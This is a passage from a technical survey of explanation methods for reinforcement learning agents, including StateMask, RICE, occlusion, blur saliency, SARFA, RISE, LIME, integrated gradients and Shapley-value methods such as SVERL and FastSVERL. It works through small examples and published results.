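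Trying every combination of steps would take far too long, so StateMask trains a second network, the mask network, to choose them. At each step, the mask network receives the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If the output is 0, the agent's own action goes ahead. If it is 1, a random action replaces it. The original policy stays fixed throughout, and the mask network learns by reinforcement learning to minimise:

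J = |η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return. The mask network could reduce this difference to zero by never replacing an action, so the method also requires it to replace at least a certain share. A step's importance is the probability that the mask network leaves the agent's action alone.

The absolute value makes training harder because updates push the masked agent's return up when it is too low and down when it is too high, which can make it oscillate around the target without settling. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit how much the mask network can change in each update and derive conditions under which the difference never grows.

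Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the original agents' returns by 5.17 percent on average and 14.98 percent at most. These small differences are limited evidence that the masking network identified unimportant steps, because in five of the games the published settings give zero weight to the term that encourages masking. In those games, a network that hardly ever replaced an action would also preserve the return.

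### Measuring fidelity by the change in return

A better test is to randomise the steps that an explainer calls important and see how much the return changes. Guo and colleagues introduced the procedure, and Cheng and colleagues adopted it:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded episode by importance and keep the top 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent.
2. Find the longest unbroken run among them.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
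4. Take random actions for the length of the run.
5. Let the original policy finish the episode, and compare the final reward with the recorded one.

Continuing the episode in the simulator matters, because a different action leads to different later states. Editing the actions in the recording alone would produce an episode that could not happen. The score is:

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

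where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and L is the length of the episode. Suppose randomising 10 steps of a 200-step episode changes the reward by half the maximum. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.5) − log(0.05), or about 2.3. If it took 40 steps to produce the same change, the score would be only about 0.9. Higher is better in this version, whereas Guo and colleagues used the opposite sign.

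StateMask scored higher than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates in every game and at every setting. Cheng and colleagues also used each method to choose 10 percent of steps at which an attack made the agent act at random. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 84.9 percentage points with StateMask's steps and 63.0 with EDGE's. In StarCraft II, it fell by 83.0 points with StateMask's steps and 77.3 with those from the simplest value-based method, a difference within the spread between runs.

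That value-based method had almost no effect in Pong, where it lowered the win rate by 0.4 points. It ranks steps by state value, but a state can have a high value because the agent is comfortably ahead, even if its next action matters little. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for this baseline, but HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between Q-values, so the poor result doesn't show how well HIGHLIGHTS would perform.

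The design of the test also favours StateMask. Both the test and the training of StateMask's mask network replace actions with random ones and measure the return, whereas EDGE learns only from recordings, without trying random actions. StateMask's lead shows that it is better at finding steps where random actions lower the return, which is one reasonable meaning of "decisive" but not the only one.

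The test also examines only the longest unbroken run, so it can miss a single crucial move elsewhere. Guo and colleagues list using several runs as a possible improvement. The test shows when the agent's actions mattered, but not why the agent chose them. Any competent Pong player has to act well just before the ball arrives, so two agents that rely on quite different features could receive the same explanation and the same score.

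### Using decisive steps to improve an agent

A more practical check is whether the chosen steps help a developer improve the agent. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses them to continue training agents that have stopped improving. Some training episodes start from the usual initial state, and others start from the most important step of an earlier episode. The agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which encourages it to try something new from that step.

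RICE uses a simpler version of StateMask. It assumes that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the trained policy's own. Masking then can't raise the average return, so the absolute value is unnecessary. The mask network maximises the return plus a small bonus for every action it replaces. This cut training time by 16.8 percent on average, with similar fidelity scores.

The assumption is questionable for the agents that RICE is meant to help. Suppose a car has learned to brake on an empty road. A random action would probably be better than braking, so the simplified mask network is rewarded for replacing the braking and marks the step as unimportant. StateMask's original objective penalises a rise in return as well as a fall, so it is less likely to miss such a mistake.

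To find out whether the choice of steps matters, Cheng and colleagues ran the same training with restarts from randomly chosen steps. These are the final scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Before | Restarts from random steps | Restarts from important steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
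| Evading malware detection (%) | 42.20 | 48.60 | 57.53 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.02 |

In driving, the important steps account for most of the improvement. In the two robot tasks, random steps do almost as well, so the gains there are weak evidence for the explanation. The results also depend on how a developer uses the steps. When the researchers restarted the driving agent only from important steps, following the earlier StateMask recipe, its score fell to 7.62, below its starting score. They attribute such failures to overfitting, in which the agent becomes too specialised in the states where it restarts.

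The agent may also have nothing left to learn at an important step. A Pong agent's move just before the ball arrives may decide the point and already be the best move available. Cheng and colleagues suggest filtering out such steps in future work, for example by checking whether the policy is still changing there.

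## How do saliency and gradient methods decide which inputs matter?

Perturbation and gradient methods are the two main ways to estimate how much an input matters to a trained network. Perturbation methods hide or blur part of the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to find how fast the output would change if the input changed slightly. Most of the methods below date from 2013 to 2019, and several were first developed to explain image classifiers.

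A small invented example makes them easier to compare. Suppose a Pong agent's Q-value for moving up depends on how visible the ball (b) and the agent's own paddle (p) are, from 0 for hidden to 1 for fully visible:

Q = 4b + 3p + 3bp

The Q-value is 10 when the ball and paddle are both in view, 4 with only the ball, 3 with only the paddle and 0 with neither. The 10 therefore includes a bonus of 3 for seeing both at once. The score display at the top of the screen has no effect on the Q-value.

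### Occlusion

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded a classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball".

For an agent that computes Q-values, the usual output to read is the Q-value of the action it chose in the original frame:

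S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

Here s is the original state, s′ is the state with a patch covered, and â is the chosen action. Every pixel under the patch gets the score S. A negative score means covering the patch raised the Q-value.

In the Pong example, hiding the ball lowers the Q-value by 10 − 3 = 7 points, and hiding the paddle lowers it by 10 − 4 = 6. The two scores add up to 13, more than the Q-value of 10, because hiding either object removes the bonus of 3. Occlusion can also produce scores that are too low. If two parts of the screen carry the same information, covering either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero.

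### Blurring part of an Atari frame

A grey square hides what is behind it, but it also adds a colour and four edges that the network may react to. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred a small region instead. Their perturbed frame is a blend of two images:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here, I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M is largest at a chosen pixel and fades to 0 with distance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the chosen pixel is on the ball, the blur makes the ball's position less certain. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which needed 256 blurred copies of an 80 × 80 frame instead of 6,400, and then enlarged the resulting map.

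Their agents were actor-critics, so they drew one map for each output. For the actor they read the logits, the raw scores (one per action) that a function called softmax turns into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(zₐ) / Σ exp(z)

Here zₐ is the logit of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The saliency score is half the squared distance between the logits before and after the blur:

S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

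For the critic, a region's saliency score is half the squared change in the state value. Squaring removes the sign, so these maps show that a region matters but not whether it favours the chosen action.

As the ball approached, the saliency maps for a strong Pong agent surprisingly highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly marked the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the game's predictability, since the ball and the opponent follow fixed rules and the agent barely needs to watch them. But their network also had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. A low score for the ball may therefore mean that the current frame adds little to what is already in memory, so it does not show that the ball's position is irrelevant.

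### Why the choice of output matters

Suppose an agent has two actions with logits 2 and 1, and blurring a region changes them to 5 and 4. The region gets a high score, ½(3² + 3²) = 9, even though blurring it has no effect on the agent's behaviour. The action probabilities stay at 73 and 27 percent because softmax depends only on the difference between logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did, which is an argument more from plausibility than from fidelity.

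If the same numbers are Q-values, the region does affect the expected return, so a score of 9 is a reasonable measure of that effect, but it still doesn't explain why the agent prefers the first action. Occlusion has the same problem when it uses a single Q-value.

### SARFA

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to explain the choice of a particular action. It illustrates the method's two requirements, specificity and relevance, with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen.

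The first requirement, specificity, is that a feature should score highly only if removing it makes the chosen action worse relative to the others. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move by roughly the same amount, so the queen should not count as a reason for the chosen move. The second requirement, relevance, is that a feature should score low if removing it mainly changes the values of other actions. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move more attractive but does not change the value of the chosen move, so Puri and colleagues do not count the pawn either.

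SARFA turns these requirements into a score as follows:

1. Remove or blur one feature, and compute the Q-values in the new state s′.
2. Apply softmax to the Q-values in both states, and find how much less likely the chosen action has become: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Leave out the chosen action, apply softmax to the rest in both states, and measure how far apart the two results are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ P′ ln(P′/P). P and P′ are the probabilities of each remaining action before and after the change. D is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge.
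4. Convert D into a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1 / (1 + D).
5. Take the harmonic mean of the two quantities: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low if either quantity is low. In the two-action example above, Δp is 0, so SARFA gives 0, while the blur method gives 9.

Papers define K differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives K as the divergence itself. By that formula, a feature that affected only the chosen action would have K = 0 and score zero, which is the opposite of what Puri and colleagues intended.

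In the invented Lunar Lander example from earlier, the Q-values above the pad are 117 for doing nothing, 118 for the left engine, 120 for the main engine and 118 for the right engine, so the agent fires the main engine. To show the whole calculation, the table compares three possible effects of hiding a feature.

| Effect of hiding the feature | Drop in chosen Q-value | Half the squared distance | Δp | K | SARFA |
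|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four Q-values fall by 20 | 20 | 800 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the main engine's falls, by 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Only the left engine's rises, by 3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the softmax probability of the main engine falls from 0.76 to 0.13, so Δp is 0.62 after rounding. The other three actions keep their relative values, so D is 0 and K is 1. The score is 2 × 0.62 / 1.62, or about 0.77.

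The third row resembles the pawn, and SARFA lowers its score but leaves it well above zero. The penalty is even weaker when Δp is small. At Δp = 0.1, halving K from 1 to 0.5 lowers the score only from 0.18 to 0.17. It is also debatable whether such a feature deserves a penalty. The left engine has the highest Q-value when the feature is hidden, so the feature is part of why the agent did not fire that engine.

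SARFA also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best action unchanged but makes the softmax probabilities more extreme, which can change which feature ranks first. In Seaquest, where the two highest Q-values differ by about 0.04, softmax gives the two actions almost equal probabilities, although a DQN always takes the one with the higher Q-value.

### Hiding many regions at once

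Occlusion, the blur method and SARFA change one region of the input at a time. RISE and LIME hide random combinations of regions, so they also measure what a region contributes when others are missing.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, build each mask by filling a coarse grid with random ones and zeros, enlarging it to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifting it by a random number of pixels. Multiplying the image by the mask darkens the hidden parts. The score of pixel i is:

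Sᵢ = (1 / pN) Σ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) Mₙ(i)

N is the number of masks, p is the probability that a grid cell stays visible, f is the output, and the sum runs over all the masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, ignoring the masks' soft edges, the score is the average output over the masks that keep pixel i. In the Pong example with p = ½, the ball scores 7 (the average of 10 and 4), the paddle 6.5, and the score display 4.25. An irrelevant pixel does not score zero in RISE, so only the differences between scores are informative.

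Large Q-values make those differences hard to measure. Suppose an agent's Q-values stay near 120 whatever the mask hides. With 1,000 masks, a given pixel stays visible in about 500, but that count typically varies by 16, or 3 percent, by chance. Because the formula divides by the expected count instead of the actual one, the pixel's score also varies by 3 percent, or about 4 points. This is more than the 3-point gap between the best and worst actions above the landing pad.

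LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one decision. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then greys out random sets of superpixels, records the output each time, and fits a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if its superpixel is visible and 0 if not, and the weights w₁, w₂, … are the scores. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's output for the altered image. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives more influence to altered images that are close to the original, where D is now the distance between the altered image and the original, and σ sets how quickly the influence fades. LIME limits the number of superpixels with non-zero weights to a fixed maximum to keep the explanation short.

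If all four combinations in the Pong example count equally, LIME gives the ball 5.5 and the paddle 4.5. With a small σ, images with both objects hidden get little weight, and the scores approach occlusion's 7 and 6. The explanation therefore depends on σ, even for the same network and frame. No weighted sum can reproduce the bonus for seeing both objects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when a network is highly non-linear near the decision, and suggest reporting how well the fit matches the network's outputs.

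### Plain gradients

A plain gradient method computes ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes as input xᵢ changes, and uses that rate or its absolute value as the input's score. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for every input, so this method needs the least computation of those covered here. Wang and colleagues used it to draw their Enduro maps.

A gradient measures how much a policy's output would change per unit change in an input. The small Mountain Car policy's preference for right over left was −1.732x + 39.067v − 0.521, so the gradient is −1.732 for position and 39.067 for velocity in every state. Velocity therefore looks 23 times as important as position, even when the car is standing still. This comparison depends on the units, and if velocity were measured in hundredths, its gradient would be 0.39. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the scores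 from the earlier example, 0.87 for position and 0 for velocity.

Gradients can also miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A Pong agent that already assigns almost all its probability to moving up could be on a similar plateau, where a slight change to any pixel makes almost no difference.

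### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid the plateau by adding up gradients along a route to the input. The route starts at a baseline value for each feature, which represents the feature's absence:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the plateau example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

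The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. With both objects hidden as the baseline, the Pong scores are 5.5 for the ball and 4.5 for the paddle, a total of 10. A program approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time. This check catches errors in the arithmetic, but it cannot show that the total is divided correctly between the features, since scores of 9 and 1 would also add up to 10.

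The argument for this particular division relies on further conditions. For example, two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical attributions, and two inputs that play the same role should get equal scores. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets such conditions. Later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness within a class of methods under four other sets of conditions.

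Integrated gradients are also linear, so the attribution for the difference between two outputs equals the difference between their attributions. To explain why a lander fired its main engine instead of its left one, a developer can subtract the attribution for the left engine's Q-value from the attribution for the main engine's. Anything that raises both Q-values equally then cancels out, without the need for the softmax that SARFA uses.

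### The choices each method leaves open

Each method has settings that the user must choose, and these settings can change the explanation as much as the choice of method does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this for the baseline, using the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give each input ½. With (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, but they explain different changes in the input, because x₁ is already 1 in the second baseline and only x₂ changes.

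Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline, so black pixels can never be scored as important when the baseline is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, but many agents have no obvious baseline like this. In Lunar Lander, setting all eight observation values to zero describes a level, motionless craft at the landing pad, which a competent agent would probably value highly. In most Atari games the background is close to black, so a black patch effectively deletes an object, while a grey patch may look like a new one.

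Some absences, such as an empty square in chess, have no natural baseline for comparison. Puri and colleagues point out that removing pieces cannot show how important an empty square is. Removal can also create states that never occur in play, such as a game of Pong without a paddle, and the network's output in those states may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

Patch size is usually a compromise. A large patch may cover both the ball and the paddle, while a small one may leave enough of an object for the network to recognise. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) tried occlusion squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on photographs and judged 35 the best balance between a sharp map and a smooth one. Smaller patches also make maps slower to compute. When Huber and colleagues occluded Atari frames, one map took about 11 seconds with one-pixel patches and 2.8 seconds with two-pixel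 patches.

In LIME, the segmentation limits what the explanation can show. If the algorithm puts the Pong ball in the same superpixel as the background around it, the ball cannot get its own score. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings across three segmentation algorithms. They chose the settings with a fidelity test, because a map can look reasonable without being faithful to the agent.

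Integrated gradients also require a path from the baseline to the input. The standard path is a straight line. With a black baseline, this path gradually brightens the whole frame, passing through dim images that the agent never saw in training. Other paths give the same total attribution but divide it differently among the inputs. For f = x₁x₂, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 before x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, and the reverse order gives it all to x₁. Among newer variants, Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to the network's gradients, and Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it.

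### Which methods remain in use

Xiong and colleagues compared four of these methods in 2024: the blur method, SARFA, LIME and integrated gradients. They also included three methods based on Shapley values, and ran every method with its default settings. They did not include occlusion or RISE, which were both part of Huber and colleagues' 2021 comparison. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey includes occlusion, RISE and plain gradients.

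Xiong and colleagues also applied the blur method to agents that receive a list of numbers, where it is harder to justify. Neighbouring pixels usually show parts of the same scene, so averaging them removes detail. In Lunar Lander, the list has vertical speed just before the craft's angle, and an average of the two has no physical meaning.

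## How do Shapley values credit features for an agent's actions and returns?

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to an output, taken over every order in which the features could become known. In the invented Pong example, if the ball becomes known first, it adds 4 to the Q-value and the paddle then adds 6, for a total of 10. In the other order, the paddle adds 3 and the ball adds 7. The averages are 5.5 for the ball and 4.5 for the paddle, so the two split equally the extra 3 that comes from knowing both. Integrated gradients gave the same scores here, but the two methods disagree for some other functions.

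### The formula and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. With n features, the score of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of features that excludes i. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i. The characteristic function v(C) gives the output when only the features in C are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when i is added to C.

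Beechey and colleagues apply this to a policy by letting v(C) be the probability that the agent takes a particular action. They call the framework SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. Its scores satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the action's probability with all features known minus its probability with none known.
- **Linearity:** if an agent follows one policy with probability α and another the rest of the time, its scores are the same weighted average of the two policies' scores.
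- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get equal scores.
- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four. Beechey and colleagues mistakenly describe nullity as a consequence of the other three. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but violates nullity because it gives credit to features that contribute nothing.

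### What an agent does when a feature is unknown

The self-driving car from earlier reads a direction and a distance on each road sign. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the car turns right. Beechey and colleagues imagine two agents that both do this. Agent A follows the direction and turns at random without it. Agent B can also work out the turn from the distance, so it turns at random only if it knows neither. Their probabilities of turning right are:

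| What the agent knows | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For agent A, direction raises the probability by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.5 and distance gets 0. For agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. The scores for turning left are the same with the signs reversed.

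The two agents act identically when the whole sign is visible. Their scores differ only because of the rows where something is missing, and a trained network has no such rows because it takes a full input. Qian and colleagues note that a policy is generally undefined when part of the state is missing, so whoever computes the Shapley values has to supply a rule for those cases.

One way to handle missing features is to retrain the agent without them, but the new agent may learn a different policy from the one that needs explaining. Another is to insert a placeholder value, but a network trained without the placeholder has not learned to treat it as "unknown". Most work instead averages the original policy's outputs over possible values of the missing features, commonly in one of two ways.

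### Conditional and marginal averages

The conditional approach averages over states that agree with the known features:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a)

Here s_C is the known part of the state, and p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when it observes s_C. Beechey and colleagues mainly use this approach. They prove that, of all policies that see only the features in C, this average approximates the original policy's action probabilities with the smallest squared error.

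The marginal approach keeps the known values and copies the missing ones from a randomly chosen state, whether or not the combination makes sense:

v(C) = Σ p(s′) π(s_C with the rest of s′, a)

The road signs show how far apart the two can be. After the first junction, the car meets a second sign that points left and gives 2 miles, and it turns left. It meets each sign equally often. Now suppose one network reads only the direction, while another reads only the distance and has learned to turn right at 10 miles and left at 2. Working out both kinds of average for the first sign gives these scores for turning right:

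| Network | Conditional: direction, distance | Marginal: direction, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only direction | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Reads only distance | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |

The conditional scores are identical because, on this route, each feature can be inferred from the other. For example, a right arrow always appears with 10 miles. The scores correctly show that either feature is enough to predict the turn, but they give half the credit to a feature the network doesn't use.

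The marginal scores identify the feature that each network uses, but they depend on the network's response to a right arrow with 2 miles and a left arrow with 10, signs the car never encounters. These two small networks respond sensibly, but a large network might respond arbitrarily to situations that its training didn't cover. Its marginal scores would then partly reflect behaviour that has no bearing on how it drives.

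Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree if the features are independent. Features are rarely independent in reinforcement learning, because the policy itself creates correlations. For example, if a lander always slows down near the ground, height and vertical speed are correlated in its recorded states, even though the simulator allows any combination.

### Two meanings of "faithful to the policy"

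Marginal and conditional scores can each count as faithful, because what a policy "depends on" can mean either the inputs its network uses or the information those inputs carry. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the application. They fitted a linear model to health records to predict deaths within five years, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features such as waist size, while marginal values gave it none.

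Chen and colleagues then tried two practical tests. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant changed the features with the highest scores to their average values. Following the marginal scores lowered the predicted risk far more, because conditional scores can credit features that the model ignores, and changing those doesn't affect its prediction. The second test simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores found more of the 40, because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had skipped. Chen and colleagues conclude that the marginal approach is better for most explanations, where the aim is to understand the model itself.

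*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) goes further and argues against ever using conditional values, which treat correlation as causation, when features are correlated. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal values for explaining a model and conditional ones for explaining a wider system in which impossible combinations could cause problems. It adds that regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves on hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones.

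Beechey and colleagues defend the conditional approach by arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. They also argue that neural networks use nearly every feature a little, so giving unused features exactly zero credit matters less than it seems. The first argument is strong, but the second is weaker because the conditional approach can give an unused feature a lot of credit. In the road-sign example, such a feature gets half.

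The choice between marginal and conditional values matters a lot for finding proxy goals. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was always beside the end wall, so either position revealed the other. Conditional values computed on those levels would have to credit the two positions equally, even for an agent that ignored the coin. Computing marginal values would separate the coin from the wall, which is the change that exposed the proxy. Marginal values are therefore better for a developer worried about proxy goals, despite their use of unrealistic states. A developer who wants to know which information is enough to predict the agent's usual behaviour has more reason to use conditional values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each score to unify the two versions, so that a reader need not choose between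 them.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL changes only v(C) to apply the same formula to outcomes, usually the expected return, and to predictions, such as a critic's estimate of that return.

For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return if the agent sees only the features in C whenever it is in the state being explained, and sees all features in every other state. Hiding a feature therefore changes the expected return only if it changes what the agent does in that state. For predictions, v(C) is the average estimate over states that match the known features, and the agent's behaviour stays the same.

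In the road-sign example, each action costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, with no discounting. The return is 8 from the first sign, which is two turns away, and 9 from the second. With conditional averages, direction and distance get equal scores, so the table gives one number for both:

| Sign | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: return | Prediction: estimated return |
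|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first sign, both features influence the turn but not the return, because the two routes are equally long. At the second sign, the features also affect the return, because a right turn takes the car off the map and earns −1. Without either feature, the car would turn at random there and average 4 points instead of 9, and Shapley values divide the difference of 5 between the two features.

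The predictions start from 8.5, the average estimate over the two signs. Seeing the first sign lowers the estimate to 8, and seeing the second raises it to 9. The scores at the first sign are negative because the agent is in a worse-than-average place, not because reading the sign does harm.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) use two small games to show that attributing a value estimate to features does not explain the return. In the first, an agent on a grid should always move north. In one starting square, its vertical coordinate gets a score of −0.5 for the Q-value, because squares closer to the goal have higher values. But the agent would move north and earn 8 points from there whether or not it knew its coordinates, so the vertical coordinate contributes nothing to the return.

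The second game, noughts and crosses, has the opposite problem. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so its value estimate is 0 in every position and every square gets a score of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent has to see those two squares to block, and the outcome scores rank them highest.

Shapley values of a value function can help explain an agent's behaviour, although the 2023 paper concludes that they have no relation to its behaviour or performance. A DQN picks its action by comparing Q-values, so attributing the difference between two Q-values helps explain the choice, but attributing a single Q-value or a critic's output does not.

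Outcome scores can also be negative, when knowing a feature makes the agent do worse. In a game where a taxi has to collect a passenger before driving to a destination, seeing the destination without the passenger's location makes the agent more likely to head the wrong way. The destination therefore gets a negative score until the passenger is on board. The paper also explained why the taxi's vertical coordinate mattered more than its horizontal one, but Beechey and colleagues reported in their later paper that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. Their explanation had seemed convincing because they had considered only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value.

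They also found that a feature's conditional scores for an action always average to exactly zero over all the states the agent visits, which limits their use in global summaries. The scores measure departures from the agent's average behaviour, and these cancel out. The same holds for predictions, as the −0.25 and +0.25 in the table show, but not for outcomes. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation.

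### Faster approximations

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(C) for every set of features. Lunar Lander has eight features and therefore 256 sets, which is manageable. Dunk City Dynasty, a NetEase basketball game in XRL-Bench, has 520 features and more than 10¹⁵⁶ sets. Beechey and colleagues consider their version of Minesweeper, with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, to be near the practical limit of exact calculation.

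Most researchers use SHAP, a software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Its general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, samples feature sets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, much as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values. The 2023 SVERL paper notes that the package treats features as independent. Researchers who applied it to agents therefore used the marginal approach, often without saying so.

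Some of those studies also applied SHAP to the chosen action, represented as a number. This works when the action is a quantity such as a force, but not when the numbers are only labels, as they are for Lunar Lander's engines. Applying SHAP to the action probabilities instead avoids this problem.

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP save time by using the network's internal structure. DeepSHAP compares the network's activity for the current state with its activity for a reference state. It then passes the difference in output back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs until it reaches the state features, and averages the resulting scores over several reference states. GradientSHAP, a randomised variant of integrated gradients, repeatedly picks a reference state and a random point on the line between that state and the current one. It computes the gradient at that point, multiplies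 it by the difference between the two states, and averages these products to get the scores. Both methods approximate Shapley values, and their results depend on the choice of reference states.

TabularSHAP, the method behind NetEase's debugging case, explains the agent through a second model. Xiong and colleagues record the agent's states and actions and train a large set of decision trees to predict the action from the state. The TreeSHAP algorithm then uses the trees' branching structure to compute their Shapley values efficiently. On Dunk City Dynasty, this took 0.003 seconds per explanation, while GradientSHAP averaged around 10 seconds.

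These scores describe the trees, which can imitate the network perfectly while relying on the wrong feature. In the road-sign example, a tree that splits only on distance would match every recorded turn of a network that uses only direction. TreeSHAP would correctly give distance all the credit for the tree's choice, but this would be completely wrong as an explanation of the network. High action agreement therefore cannot establish that TabularSHAP's scores are faithful when features are correlated, although TabularSHAP scored well on some of XRL-Bench's fidelity tests.

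### FastSVERL

SHAP's general-purpose sampling starts again for every state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train networks that produce SVERL's conditional scores for any state in a single pass. Their method, FastSVERL, explains an action in three steps:

1. Train a characteristic model to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with random features hidden. Many states look alike once some features are hidden, so the best the model can do is predict their average, which is the conditional v(C).
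2. Train a Shapley model that outputs one score per feature. For a random set C, the scores of the features in C should add up to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the value with nothing known. Training minimises the squared error, with sets drawn in proportions that make the Shapley values the best solution.
3. Add up the scores, and spread any difference from the correct total equally over the features so that efficiency holds.

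The characteristic model also uses a placeholder for hidden features, but it learns what the placeholder means, unlike the original policy.

Outcomes are harder to explain because hiding features changes the agent's actions and therefore its return. Estimating each return separately would mean solving a learning problem for every pair of state and feature set. FastSVERL instead trains one value network that takes the pair as an extra input. The network can learn from new episodes or from the agent's old ones, and reusing old episodes was faster in the experiments.

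Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for them to compute exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each kind of model they tested. A Shapley model trained on an approximate characteristic model was less accurate than one trained on exact values, because errors in the characteristic model carried over to it.

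Larger versions tested whether training remained practical:

| Guesses allowed | Features | States, at least | Updates for characteristic model | Updates for Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
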